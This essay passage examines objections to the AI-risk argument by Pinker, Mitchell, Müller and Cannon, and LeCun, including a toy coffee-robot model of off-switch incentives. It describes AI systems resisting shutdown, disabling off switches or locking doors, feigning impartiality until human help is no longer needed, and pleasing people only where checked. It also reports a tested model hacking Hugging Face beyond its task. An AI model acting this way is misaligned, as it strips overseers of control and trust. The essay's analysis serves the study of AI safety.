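Late in the conversation, Pinker made a better objection that didn't depend on the machine being stupid. He conceded that the worry might make sense if AI research meant building systems that optimize a list of goals by any means available, "as opposed to building tools that solve specific problems". He was disputing the premise that advanced AI will be a goal-directed agent. Russell partly agreed. He called it "completely broken" to design AI around a fixed objective, and he wants machines that treat people's preferences as uncertain. He said even that design could fail, because a machine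 might change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. The strength of Pinker's objection depends on what companies choose to build, and training systems on the results of long tasks makes them less like the tools he had in mind.

He also argued that whatever makes an AI's failures hard to foresee would limit the AI too. It could not predict chaotic human reactions either, and it would have to learn about the physical world by running experiments, which can go no faster than the physical processes involved. This is a stronger objection to a machine that conquers everyone in an afternoon than to one that works on the problem for years.

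Russell and Pinker agreed more about the odds of catastrophe than about the argument. Russell didn't think it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy us, because he expected early warnings and then either a technical solution or strict limits. Pinker's deeper complaint was about priorities. If extinction is infinitely bad, he said, we seem obliged to attend to any risk above zero, including the evolution of toxic killer gerbils that nibble everyone to death. Russell asked whether he would dismiss the gerbils if people were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on breeding them. Pinker's complaint is fair against anyone who argues from a tiny probability, but the five-premise argument doesn't need one, because each of its premises is put forward as fairly likely.

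### Hume, the iPhone and the bee

In the same conversation Pinker accepted the orthogonality thesis, though he called it a "fancy-schmancy" name for David Hume's distinction between our goals and our intelligence. Hume wrote that reason is the slave of the passions, which Pinker takes to mean that reasoning alone cannot supply the goals it serves. Anyone who accepts the thesis must accept that a superintelligence could have making paperclips as its only goal. Pinker can still call such a machine unintelligent, but he would then be criticizing its goal, and the machine would be just as good at getting steel. Melanie Mitchell is more consistent on this point because she rejects the thesis.

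Pinker did suggest a route from reason to morality. He argued that an agent that needs to persuade others, or whose interests depend on how they treat it, can't expect them to accept that only its own interests count, because there is no logical difference between "me" and "you". It is therefore pushed towards something like the Golden Rule. This may well be true of people who need one another, but a superintelligence that could do without human cooperation wouldn't be in that position, and one that still needed our help might only have to claim to be impartial until it no longer needed us.

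Pinker addresses self-preservation separately. He thinks the argument that an intelligent system must protect its own survival "at all costs" because it can't achieve anything once it is gone is a fallacy. He points out that his iPhone does nothing to stop him from dropping it into a toilet or letting its battery run down, and that a honeybee dies for its colony when it stings, because its barbed stinger stays in the victim.

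The iPhone shows that a complicated machine need not protect itself, but this doesn't contradict the theory of instrumental convergence. Bostrom limits the theory to agents with "a sufficient level of intelligence", and a phone can't predict that falling into a toilet would damage it. Russell's coffee robot is a fairer test, because it can plan ahead. Pinker makes a more useful point when he says that nobody would buy a phone that whined and cried as its battery ran down. Customers will reject self-preservation when it is visible and annoying, but they may pay extra for it in other forms, such as an assistant that finds a way to finish the job when something interrupts it.

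The bee fits instrumental convergence rather well. On Pinker's description, its goal is the survival of the colony, and its own body is a means to that goal. The theory predicts that an agent will protect itself while this serves its goal and stop when it doesn't. A paperclip maximizer that had used up everything else would turn its own hardware into paperclips. The bee's willingness to die doesn't make it harmless to intruders, because it dies defending the hive. An AI that ran as many copies could likewise treat each copy as expendable while resisting any attempt to change the goal they shared.

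However, Pinker is right about the stronger claim, and he did not make it up. Omohundro wrote in 2008 that an AI built without special precautions "will resist being turned off", and he did not qualify this with "probably".

### Misunderstanding and not caring

Pinker also argues that a clever machine could not misread a request. His phrase "blunders of misunderstanding" covers only a machine that gets the meaning wrong. A machine might also understand the instruction perfectly and still do what nobody wanted, because it has no interest in what the speaker meant. Similarly, a lawyer who finds a loophole in a contract usually knows exactly what the other side intended.

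The dispute is older than Pinker's essay. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI whose goal came from a neural network trained to recognise smiling faces, and suggested that it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces. In 2006 Bill Hibbard, who had proposed giving a superintelligence the goal of human happiness, objected that this AI was supposed to be intelligent enough to control the galaxy but not intelligent enough to tell a smiley face from a human one. Yudkowsky answered that critics kept imagining a ghost in the machine, a sensible inner agent who reads the code and corrects the programmers' mistakes. The AI may know the difference, but if its goal is a high score from the network, and the network scores both kinds of face alike, that knowledge gives it no reason to prefer people.

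In 2014 Loosemore, who taught at Wells College, gave the most detailed argument on Pinker's side. His Maverick Nanny is an AI meant to make humans happy that puts them all on dopamine drips over their protests. Any superintelligence, he says, would know that its own reasoning can go wrong, because many of its concepts are vague, its probabilities contain errors, and it has to cut its searches short. So when the programmers tell the Nanny that the drip plan is one of these errors, it cannot coherently reply that it doesn't care, because it would be treating a conclusion as beyond question while knowing that its conclusions are fallible. Loosemore calls this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He expects a machine that noticed the contradiction to redesign itself to take in as much context as possible.

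He also thinks that the Nanny belongs to a kind of AI nobody has managed to build, in which explicit goal statements sit on top of a logical reasoning engine and one bad statement can ruin everything. He contrasts it with systems that reach an answer by satisfying many weak constraints at once, and he counts people as about seven billion of those constraints. He was a little more cautious in a version of the paper that he posted to a discussion forum, *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, where he said only that the redesigned machine would "(probably)" be safer.

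A reply on the forum, *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, locates the problem in the goal. Suppose the Nanny's goal is to make human brain chemistry resemble a certain sample as closely as possible, and the programmers protest that they never meant this. The Nanny can believe them and be humble about its reasoning, but what they meant is not part of its goal, and it has made no mistake about brain chemistry. Loosemore's argument does work for a machine whose goal is to make people happy in the sense its programmers intended. For that machine, the drip plan is a guess about what they intended, and their protests are overwhelming evidence against the guess. Its intelligence would make it safe only because it already had the right goal.

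Yudkowsky warns that an AI told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. He and Loosemore both like the idea of code that checks plans against the programmers' intentions, and Loosemore has a good answer to the example. He asks why the AI rewired the programmers before asking them, if it was supposed to ask first. A rule to ask first is different from a goal of getting approval, and designers want the rule. Yudkowsky's story *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* shows how easily they might get the goal instead. It describes a wish-granting machine with a "Regret Button" and strong instructions to avoid any future in which the user presses it. When the user reaches for the button, a burning beam falls on them before they can press it, so the machine has done what its makers specified.

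Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at MIRI, summed up this side of the argument as "the genie knows, but doesn't care". His case depends on the order of events. Programmers choose the goal of an early and fairly weak AI, when neither they nor the AI can say exactly what humans value. The AI may later understand their intentions better than they do, but by then it already has a goal and judges everything by it. It would not help to tell the early AI to adopt better values once it is clever enough to find them, because the programmers would have to express that instruction in a form the early AI could follow, and any mistake in it would persist.

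### What language models changed

In 2020 Pinker complained that if you asked Google or Siri for music players without a camera, you got a long list of players with discussions of their cameras. Language models now handle such requests easily, which supports his view that an intelligent machine would not misunderstand what we want. If GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, can usually tell what people mean, a machine able to rewire brains could too.

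In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) says that MIRI's researchers expected it to be hard to write down an explicit function that judges outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would, and also hard to make an AI care about those judgments. He explicitly does not claim that they expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand human values. Barnett thinks GPT-4 comes close to providing the function, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and usually get a reasonable answer. As evidence of what MIRI used to say, he cites a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares called Mickey Mouse's broom in *Fantasia*, which follows orders so literally that it floods the room, "pretty realistic" as a picture of AI.

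Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He said the hard part is getting something into an AI's preferences, and that the complexity of human values makes the target smaller. He compared progress on prediction to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine. Soares added that answering moral questions as well as an ordinary person is far from naming something a superintelligence could safely pursue without limit, because small errors in a model of human judgment would lead to large differences in the outcome. He also regards the choice of goal as less than a fifth of the problem.

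Other readers argued about how useful the new function is. One pointed out that a program could also call a random phone number and ask whoever answers what is good, and nobody thinks that would make a superintelligence safe. Another replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and knows nothing about the decision, whereas a language model can be part of the system making it. A third noted that a better model of the world makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. If so, the important question is whether training is more likely to produce the intended goal than a wrong one, and an AI's excellent grasp of human values doesn't settle that.

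Barnett seems right that something important has changed. Bensinger's argument relied on understanding arriving too late, but it arrived early. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised, as a tagline, the remark that controlling the earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". GPT-4 could understand many English sentences but was nowhere near controlling the earth's destiny. Bensinger has acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky did not expect such language ability so soon. He also pictured programmers writing a utility function by hand, which is not how anyone makes a language model. Developers can now train a system that already has a fair idea of what they mean, and can use its judgment in the training.

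It is harder to tell whether such a system cares about what its users mean. GPT-4 mostly does what they intend, rather than only describing it. Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, allows that it might only be predicting human morality, or even lying about its motives, but he thinks it simpler to suppose that its training generalized in the natural way. His explanation is the simpler one for a chat model that people watch closely, but GPT-4's behaviour is weaker evidence about a more capable successor. A system that shared our goals would behave the same as one that merely found it useful to please us wherever we could check the results, so good behaviour there can't distinguish them.

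How much this matters depends on what people want the AI for. Soares had in mind a superintelligence that pursues its idea of the good as hard as it can, in which case small errors in that idea could be fatal. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* proposes a more modest aim, an AI that follows instructions and reliably rejects any option that involves going rogue. Its idea of the good could be rather imperfect, and it would still be safe as long as it kept rejecting those options. A paperclip maximizer could understand the same instructions just as well, but it would follow them only as long as doing so got it more paperclips.

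## Mitchell: goals cannot be separated from intelligence

Pinker accepts that goals and intelligence are separate, but struggles to explain why a brilliant machine couldn't want only paperclips. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, avoids this difficulty by rejecting the separation. She thinks a mind's goals develop together with its intelligence, so nobody could build a superintelligence and then give it any goal they liked. If she is right, replacing the paperclip maximizer with a better example won't fix the case for AI risk, because the case depends on the premise that an advanced AI's goal need not include what humans value.

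### From the climate to paperclips

Mitchell made the argument in a 2019 New York Times essay, *We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'*. The essay doesn't mention paperclips. In it, Mitchell responds to Stuart Russell's example of a superintelligent climate control system that is told to return carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do it by reducing the human population to zero. Mitchell finds this machine implausible because it is supposed to surpass humans in general wisdom and social skills while keeping a computer's speed and precision, yet it lacks common sense.

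She replies that human intelligence is "a strongly integrated system" in which emotions, desires and a sense of self can't easily be separated from the rest. In her view, if anyone ever creates a generally intelligent machine, its objectives will develop along with its other qualities because it will live in human society and culture, and people won't be able to simply "insert" them. Mitchell also says that general intelligence requires common sense, values and social judgment, and that these will temper how the machine pursues its objectives.

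She also doubts that a thinking machine would keep all of a computer's advantages. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter asked whether a thinking computer would be able to add fast, and answered "perhaps not". People can't directly use their neurons to add up a grocery bill, and a thinking program might not have direct access to its own circuits either. But this wouldn't limit the machine much, because it could use a calculator far faster than people can.

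*Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) draws on research into embodied cognition, the theory that thinking depends on the body, perception and emotion. Neuroscientists have found that the brain structures behind thought are closely connected to those that control the senses and movement. Psychologists and linguists have argued that many abstract concepts rest on physical ones, as everyday metaphors suggest. Mitchell concludes that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the possibility of a "pure rationality" separable from emotions and cultural biases, and she criticizes Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and his paperclip example for assuming that such a rationality is possible. She returned to both in a 2022 essay for Quanta Magazine, *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, where she argued that an AI's goals would probably have to develop through its own "social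 and cultural upbringing".

Mitchell evidently doesn't think AI is harmless, as her more recent writing has often been about the faults of existing systems. In July 2025 she announced in her newsletter that she had written a column for *Science* on why chatbots lie, gaslight and blackmail. In June 2026 The Yale Review published her essay "Jagged Intelligence", whose subtitle refers to "dangerous unknowns" at the heart of large language models.

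Mitchell's forecast in the 2019 essay that generally intelligent AI would take "many decades, if not centuries" is now mainly of historical interest. In September 2026, CBS News reported in *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* that the AI Futures Project, a group led by a former OpenAI researcher, estimated superintelligence was one to ten years away. That group is among the most worried, and its estimate may be wrong too, but hardly anyone who follows the field would now write "centuries". Mitchell's argument about goals doesn't depend on the date, but her conclusion that speculation about superintelligence can't guide policy was easier to accept when superintelligence seemed so far away.

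### The argument in steps

Mitchell's argument can be written as four premises and a conclusion:

1. In humans, general intelligence is inseparable from emotions, values and social judgment.
2. The same will be true of any generally intelligent machine, at least one that operates in the human world.
3. The goals of such a machine will therefore develop through its life among people, and nobody will be able to insert them.
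4. Common sense and social judgment will temper goals that develop in this way.
5. So a generally intelligent machine would not wipe out humanity for the sake of paperclips or the climate.

A good deal of evidence supports the first premise, although "embodied cognition" covers many different claims. The second premise goes well beyond the evidence, all of which comes from humans, who share one evolutionary history. Mitchell admits in the 2019 essay, "I can't prove it." If every intelligent creature we know has values of a certain kind, this could be because intelligence requires them or because the same process produced all the creatures.

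Language models are the first serious test of Mitchell's view. They have no bodies, yet they have picked up much of the common sense that she thought machines were missing. This counts against the idea that common sense needs a body. It counts less against her wider view that goals cannot be separated from intelligence, because the models learned from text written by people who had bodies and grew up in societies, and may have absorbed some of those people's values along with their common sense.

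*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues from evolution rather than neuroscience. It calls paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation between intelligence and values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to keep organisms alive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is probably true, but it wouldn't protect the people in a paperclip scenario. A lion's values are part of its intelligence, but they don't include the welfare of antelopes. Similarly, what an AI learns to care about would depend on what its training rewarded, which may or may not include human welfare.

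The fourth premise has a similar gap. Common sense includes knowing that people don't want to die for the sake of the climate, and it is hard to imagine a superintelligence that didn't know this. But knowing it is different from caring about it, as the dispute over Pinker's "blunders of misunderstanding" showed. Mitchell would have to answer that a mind can't know this without caring about it. That is a substantial claim, and research showing that emotions are involved in human thought doesn't establish it, because those emotions need not include concern for people.

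Her view also bears on two other premises of the risk argument. She suspects that "irrational" biases are part of what makes people generally intelligent. If so, an advanced AI would have such biases too, and its preferences might never become fully coherent. It would also be less able to overpower us if it couldn't combine human breadth with a computer's precision. But people have many biases and still carry out long and ruthless plans, so these limitations wouldn't protect us much unless they were severe.

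### Possible or likely

Bostrom's thesis is that almost any level of intelligence *could* go with almost any goal. Mitchell sometimes writes as though she had refuted this, which would require showing that a large class of these combinations is impossible. But she can weaken the risk argument without refuting the thesis, because the argument is about machines that people will actually build. She only has to show that those machines are unlikely to have goals that are bad for us, even if machines with such goals are possible. Suppose someone gives each of the argument's five premises an 80 per cent chance. If Mitchell persuaded them to lower the one about human values to 40 per cent, their figure for the whole argument would fall from about one in three to about one in six.

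Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, distinguish two versions of the orthogonality thesis. In the weak version, almost any combination of intelligence and goal could exist in some environment. In the strong version, almost any combination could exist in every environment. Mitchell's claim is about machines "that operate in our human world", so it and the weak version could both be true. A mind that wanted only paperclips might be possible in some environment but very hard to produce in a society that trains its machines on human conversation.

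Defenders of the orthogonality thesis often argue only that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible, then talk as if they had shown that one is likely, as *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues. Some go further and treat intelligence and goals as statistically unrelated. If that were true, and if only a tiny share of possible goals allowed humans to survive, disaster would be almost certain. But the two papers people usually cite for the thesis, by Bostrom and by Stuart Armstrong, support only the claim about possibility. Bostrom thinks simple goals would be easier to build than humanlike ones, so he doesn't regard every goal as equally likely.

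The author ran two small polls to find out how common the confusion was. In the first, 14 of 16 people said the thesis implied little or no relationship between intelligence and goals, though some may have meant only that neither logically implies the other. In the second, which was reworded, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility. The samples are too small and the results too inconsistent to show much, except that the word "orthogonality" is easy to misread.

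The post also lists reasons to expect intelligent machines to have decent goals. The author thinks the most important may be that software engineers overwhelmingly don't want to wipe out the world, so they will mostly try to build AI with goals compatible with ours. Another reason, close to Mitchell's idea, is that modelling social behaviour may be impossible, or much harder, without some genuine sense of social responsibility. The author doesn't say how likely any of this is. But a defender can't answer Mitchell by quoting the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis doesn't cover which minds training will produce.

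*Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence) takes a better approach. It agrees that ruthless sociopathy is "a very specific and strange thing for me to expect", and says the discussion should be about future AI algorithms and their properties. An argument about those properties could be wrong, but it would address the right question.

### Müller and Cannon: two kinds of intelligence

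The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reach a conclusion like Mitchell's without using neuroscience. They reduce the case for AI risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

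To escape human control, a machine would need general intelligence, the kind humans have, and more of it than humans have. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at achieving whatever goal one has. People can reflect on their goals and change them, sometimes for ethical reasons, and a machine with much more general intelligence should be able to do the same. So if "intelligence" means general intelligence in both claims, the orthogonality thesis looks false. If it means instrumental intelligence in both, it is unclear why the machine would threaten the whole human species.

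Müller and Cannon imagine AlphaGo+++, a vastly improved version of the program that beat the best human Go players. In the usual stories, it realises that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never also realise that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, or that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they write that the line between what it does and doesn't realise "seems to be arbitrary."

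They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who finds good ways to follow orders, and a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. A Go program that starts thinking about banks and power stations is acting like the general, so they think it should also be able to ask whether its goal is worth pursuing. But the general who gives up a battle still wants to win the war, and she changes her plan to serve that goal, as a paperclip maximizer would. Their other example is an adult who lets a child win at chess, and he too is acting on something he already cared about, the child's enjoyment.

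In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, replied in defence of the risk argument. Häggström says the Go machine could think about promises as easily as about banks, but whether it would agree that keeping them is better depends on what "better" means. Intelligence also helps an agent avoid false beliefs, so a more intelligent agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", then the claim that keeping a promise is better, everything else being equal, is false, and the machine would be right to reject it. If "better" means "breaks fewer of the Ten Commandments", the machine could agree that killing everyone is worse and do it anyway, because it doesn't care about the commandments.

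Häggström expects a superintelligence to be able to reflect on its final goal, though he isn't sure how often it would. Like Bostrom, he thinks it would rarely change the goal, but he describes an exception in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt the goal of preserving ecosystems. If it refuses, its captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips. The maximizer gives up its goal because doing so leads to more paperclips.

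The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than office supplies. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its mind for this reason would never have been a paperclip maximizer. Its real goal would have been something like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". He later admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent agent can have a stable final goal like maximizing paperclips, which is part of what the critics dispute.

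Häggström says intelligence alone would make a machine good only if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it but gives it some probability, so it lowers his estimate of the risk, but not to zero. Even if all three were true, we might not be safe. If pleasure were all that mattered morally, a perfectly moral superintelligence would have reason to convert our brains into some arrangement of matter that feels more pleasure per kilogram. Müller and Cannon themselves think some arguments support the view that human extinction would be ethically best.

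Häggström seems to have the better of this exchange. The risk argument needs a machine that can out-plan and outmanoeuvre people, and it makes no difference whether we call that ability general or instrumental. Müller and Cannon accept that such a machine could have purely instrumental superintelligence, and even that it might cause a catastrophe. They doubt that it could take a wide enough view of the world to threaten humanity without also coming to question its goal. One incident offers a little evidence that a wider view need not bring better goals. CBS News mentions that in 2026 an AI model that OpenAI was testing hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The model went well beyond its task, and if it reflected on whether it should, that didn't stop it. This was a single incident involving a system far short of superintelligence, so it can't settle the matter.

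Häggström's defence is weaker for an AI without a definite final goal. He doubts that humans have one, and thinks this is why we try out different aims in life until one suits us. An AI with goals as unsettled as ours might well revise them on reflection, but Müller and Cannon haven't shown that it would revise them in our favour.

### If nobody can insert a goal

Russell warned that humans will lose if they "insert the wrong objective" into something cleverer than they are, and the factory AI in Bostrom's book gets its goal in much the same way. So Mitchell did not invent the idea that people would insert goals into a machine, and "it won't work like that" is a fair reply to these versions of the argument.

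It is a weak reply to Yudkowsky, who agrees that nobody knows how to give an advanced AI a chosen goal and thinks this is a large part of the danger. If designers could do that, they could at least try to give it a good one.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, so it doesn't require that goals can be inserted into an already intelligent machine either. Mitchell describes it as implying a machine that becomes superintelligent with no goals of its own and then waits for humans to supply some. But a machine whose goals developed alongside its intelligence from the start of training, and which ended up pursuing only paperclips, would be just as good an example of the thesis.

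In the 2022 essay, Mitchell notes that many alignment researchers themselves distrust inserting goals into machines. Some hope that machines will instead infer what people value by watching how they behave, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Mitchell doubts that this will work for ideas like kindness or truthfulness, which depend heavily on context. For example, we want an AI to be truthful, but sometimes we also want it to protect someone's privacy or avoid insulting them. A defender of the case for AI risk could make the same argument that good values are hard to give to a machine.

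She also tells a story about a programmer who wanted his Roomba to stop bumping into furniture. He connected it to a neural network, rewarded speed and penalized hits to the front bumper, and the Roomba learned to drive backward. He had influenced its behavior without getting what he wanted. Mitchell would presumably say that a generally intelligent machine would know what he meant, but such a machine might still drive backward if its training had rewarded that.

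### What an upbringing guarantees

Humans are the only generally intelligent beings we can study, and they have everything on Mitchell's list. They have emotions, common sense and a sense of self, and they grow up in a society that teaches them how to behave, yet some of them do terrible things. A commenter in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* found it plausible that AIs would have these attributes, but pointed out that sociopaths have them too, and we wouldn't want sociopaths to have superhuman intelligence. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* denies that psychopaths are a counterexample to a link between social understanding and social concern, because no known human completely lacks social instincts. That may be true, but the social instincts psychopaths have don't always stop them from harming people.

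Ordinary people have the same problem. Slave owners were often affectionate parents and good neighbours, and their society had taught them whose suffering counted. Most people today care a lot about their friends and very little about the animals they eat. A machine that develops within human culture could learn from us that it is normal to care little about less intelligent creatures.

The comparison still partly supports Mitchell. Hardly anyone, however clever or cruel, has wanted to sacrifice everyone alive for a single product. If the goals of advanced AIs varied only as much as human goals do, a paperclip maximizer would be extremely unlikely, and we would have more reason to fear something like a tyrant. A tyrant who could not be overthrown would also be a catastrophe, but he would probably want some people left alive.

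Whether AIs will resemble us even this closely depends on how companies make them. A child is born with an evolved readiness to care what other people think, and upbringing works partly because of this. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* calls this drive "Approval Reward", and says the belief that alignment is hard is closely tied to the belief that advanced AI will lack it. It also notes that language models behave in some of the ways this drive produces, as one would expect of systems that learn largely by imitating people. So Mitchell's view is more plausible for an AI that gets most of its character from human writing than for one that developers have shaped mainly by rewarding results.

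An AI that closely resembled humans might still be unsafe. The person who shared Mitchell's 2021 paper on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that emotions might increase the risk. Mitchell's list of the attributes of human intelligence also includes "a strong sense of selfhood and autonomy". A machine with that sense of self might resist being switched off simply because it wanted to live, whereas a paperclip maximizer would resist only because being switched off would mean fewer paperclips.

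## LeCun: nobody would build it without safeguards

Mitchell expects an intelligent machine to pick up decent goals by growing up among people. Yann LeCun, who was Facebook's chief AI scientist when he made his best-known statement on the subject in 2019, expects engineers to build them in. He accepts that a machine with a badly chosen objective could do harm, but thinks nobody competent would build one without safeguards. Pinker had also accused the imagined designers of stupidity. LeCun had to defend the charge against Russell in a public argument, and the details of his defence are more important than the charge itself.

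### The 2019 exchange

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 26 September 2019), by LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argued that people fear an AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. Like Pinker, they traced that drive to evolution, and they gave the example of orangutans, which are clever but largely solitary, and whose females don't seek dominance. They argued that AI systems never evolved a survival instinct, so "intelligence can serve whatever goals we set for it". This is close to the orthogonality thesis, but LeCun and Zador found it reassuring because they assumed that people would set the goals.

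LeCun posted the article on Facebook, and the debate that followed is preserved as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Commenter Elliot Olds objected that an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down even without a survival instinct, because a shutdown would stop it making money. Russell added the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off on the way, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. The best plan for fetching coffee then includes pressing the button, however unlikely the human is to interfere. Russell called this "a simple mathematical observation".

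LeCun answered with five numbered points:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, its reason to preserve itself disappears and anyone can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Only someone rather incompetent would leave out a way of adding new terms later, when the machine behaves badly in ways nobody foresaw. People use education and laws for this.
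4. Even a superintelligent machine has physical needs and weak points. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine built only to neutralize the first would win every time if it had similar computing power, because specialized machines always beat general ones.

The first point is right about a robot that fetches one cup and has no goals afterwards. It doesn't apply to a lasting task, such as running a power grid, or to Bostrom's machine that keeps recounting its million paperclips. The fourth and fifth are about whether humans could win a fight, so they bear on the premise that a capable enough system would succeed. The fifth also works only if the defending machine recognises an attack in time and has the right goals itself. Bengio guessed that this was why Russell had compared the idea to something the National Rifle Association would like.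 Russell also called Zador's similar proposal for armed protector robots "frankly terrifying". LeCun later said he had in mind something closer to police, with jurisdiction over AI systems only.

LeCun's second and third points matter most for the paperclip maximizer. In them, he grants that the objective is dangerous without safeguards but denies that anyone would leave them out. He compared Russell's warning to saying that cars without brakes would kill people, and asked why we would be so stupid as to leave out the brakes.

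Zador, by contrast, doubted that killing the human would ever be the best plan. A robot that tried it would risk retaliation, and a robot too powerful to fear retaliation would have endless other ways to protect itself, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Killing people would be a needlessly extreme solution, like answering 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4. Russell replied that pressing the button was the best plan in the problem as he had defined it, and that a robot nobody could ever switch off was one of the things he was trying to avoid. Zador's argument makes murder less likely, but it doesn't make people less likely to lose control of the robot.

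Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, mostly sided with LeCun. She wrote that it would be odd to build a coffee robot that could kill people and not teach it that coffee isn't worth a life, and she asked why we would build machines that don't share our values. Russell answered, "That's what we are doing, all the time," and gave the example of social media systems that choose posts to get as many clicks as possible.

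LeCun pointed out that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell said this supported his point. Facebook's system wasn't very clever, he argued, but it was very powerful because it reached billions of people for hours every day, and capable engineers had still given it the wrong objective. LeCun thought this was unremarkable because the company had dealt with the bad side effects once they appeared, as makers of early jetliners did after some of the planes lost their wings.

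The Facebook case refutes the claim that only stupid people choose bad objectives, at least for powerful systems that are not very intelligent. It also supports LeCun's third point, because the company did change the objective. But Facebook's ranking system could not predict or prevent that change. An AI that plans ahead would have a reason to prevent such a change, as Bostrom argued in 2003.

### The coffee robot with numbers

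Russell's robot is simple enough to solve, and a milder version, in which it disables its own off switch and leaves the human alone, shows what a safeguard term can do. Suppose delivered coffee is worth 1 to the robot and nothing else is worth anything. There is a 0.01 chance that somebody switches it off on the way, and disabling the switch is free. If the robot leaves the switch alone, it expects 0.99. If it disables the switch, it expects 1, so it gains 0.01 by doing so. Designers can change the result by adding a penalty, and circumstances can change it back:

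| Case | Leave the switch alone | Get round the switch | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 1.00 | Disables the switch |
| Penalty of 0.02 for disabling it | 0.99 | 0.98 | Leaves it alone |
| Same penalty, but a 0.05 chance of switch-off | 0.95 | 0.98 | Disables the switch |
| Same penalty, original chance, and locking the kitchen door costs 0.002 | 0.99 | 0.998 | Locks the door |
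| Five goods worth 1 in total, no penalty | 0.99 | 1.00 | Disables the switch |
| Four goods worth 0.9, plus the owner's control worth 0.1 | 0.991 | 0.90 | Leaves it alone |

LeCun said that "simple terms in the objective" could prevent the behaviour, and in this model he is right, because any penalty above 0.01 removes the incentive. Russell had said that nobody could address his point because it was mathematics, but his mathematics applies only to the robot he described, and LeCun was proposing a different one.

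The penalty must exceed the chance of a switch-off multiplied by the value of what the robot would lose, and designers may know neither number in advance. If they make the penalty enormous to be safe, the robot may not work. Suppose the penalty is 1,000 and the robot has a one-in-a-thousand chance of knocking the switch by accident. The expected penalty for moving at all is then 1, so the robot never fetches the coffee. A company with a product to sell would have to lower the penalty or define "disable" to exclude accidents.

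The locked door is a harder problem because the robot never touches its switch. The designers can penalize locked doors, but the robot might then set off while its owner is asleep or start up a second robot to finish the job. Richard Mallah, another participant in the Facebook thread, wrote that there are too many caveats to add each one to an objective by hand. A general penalty for anything that makes the owner less able to switch the robot off would cover more cases, but someone would still have to decide whether it applies when the robot persuades her not to use the switch.

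But safeguards don't have to cover every route. The robot takes an uncovered route only if doing so lowers its reward by less than 0.01, so designers can do a lot of good by blocking the routes below that threshold. This makes LeCun's approach reasonable for a weak robot, but a very capable one would have far more routes below the threshold, including some the designers couldn't have thought of.

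Giving the robot several values instead of just coffee doesn't by itself remove its incentive to disable the switch. A robot that cares about coffee (0.3), a tidy kitchen (0.25), healthy plants (0.2), a well-exercised dog (0.15) and answered letters (0.1) can provide none of these while it is off, so it still gains 0.01 by disabling the switch. If a neighbour would water the plants and walk the dog anyway, the robot has only 0.65 to lose and the gain falls to 0.0065, which is still positive. The incentive disappears if the robot values the owner's ability to switch it off instead of answered letters, as in the last row of the table. Disabling the switch then destroys something the robot values, which has exactly the same effect as LeCun's safeguard, a penalty of 0.1. An argument that advanced AI will have many values therefore doesn't answer Russell unless it gives a reason to expect this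 kind of value among them.

LeCun also claimed that instrumental goals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired ones. He argued that otherwise orangutans would try to dominate others. An animal might ignore a gain as small as 0.01, but the toy robot doesn't, because it always picks the plan with the highest score. It is also unclear what an orangutan, which lives mostly alone, would gain from dominating others.

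### What the toy model assumes

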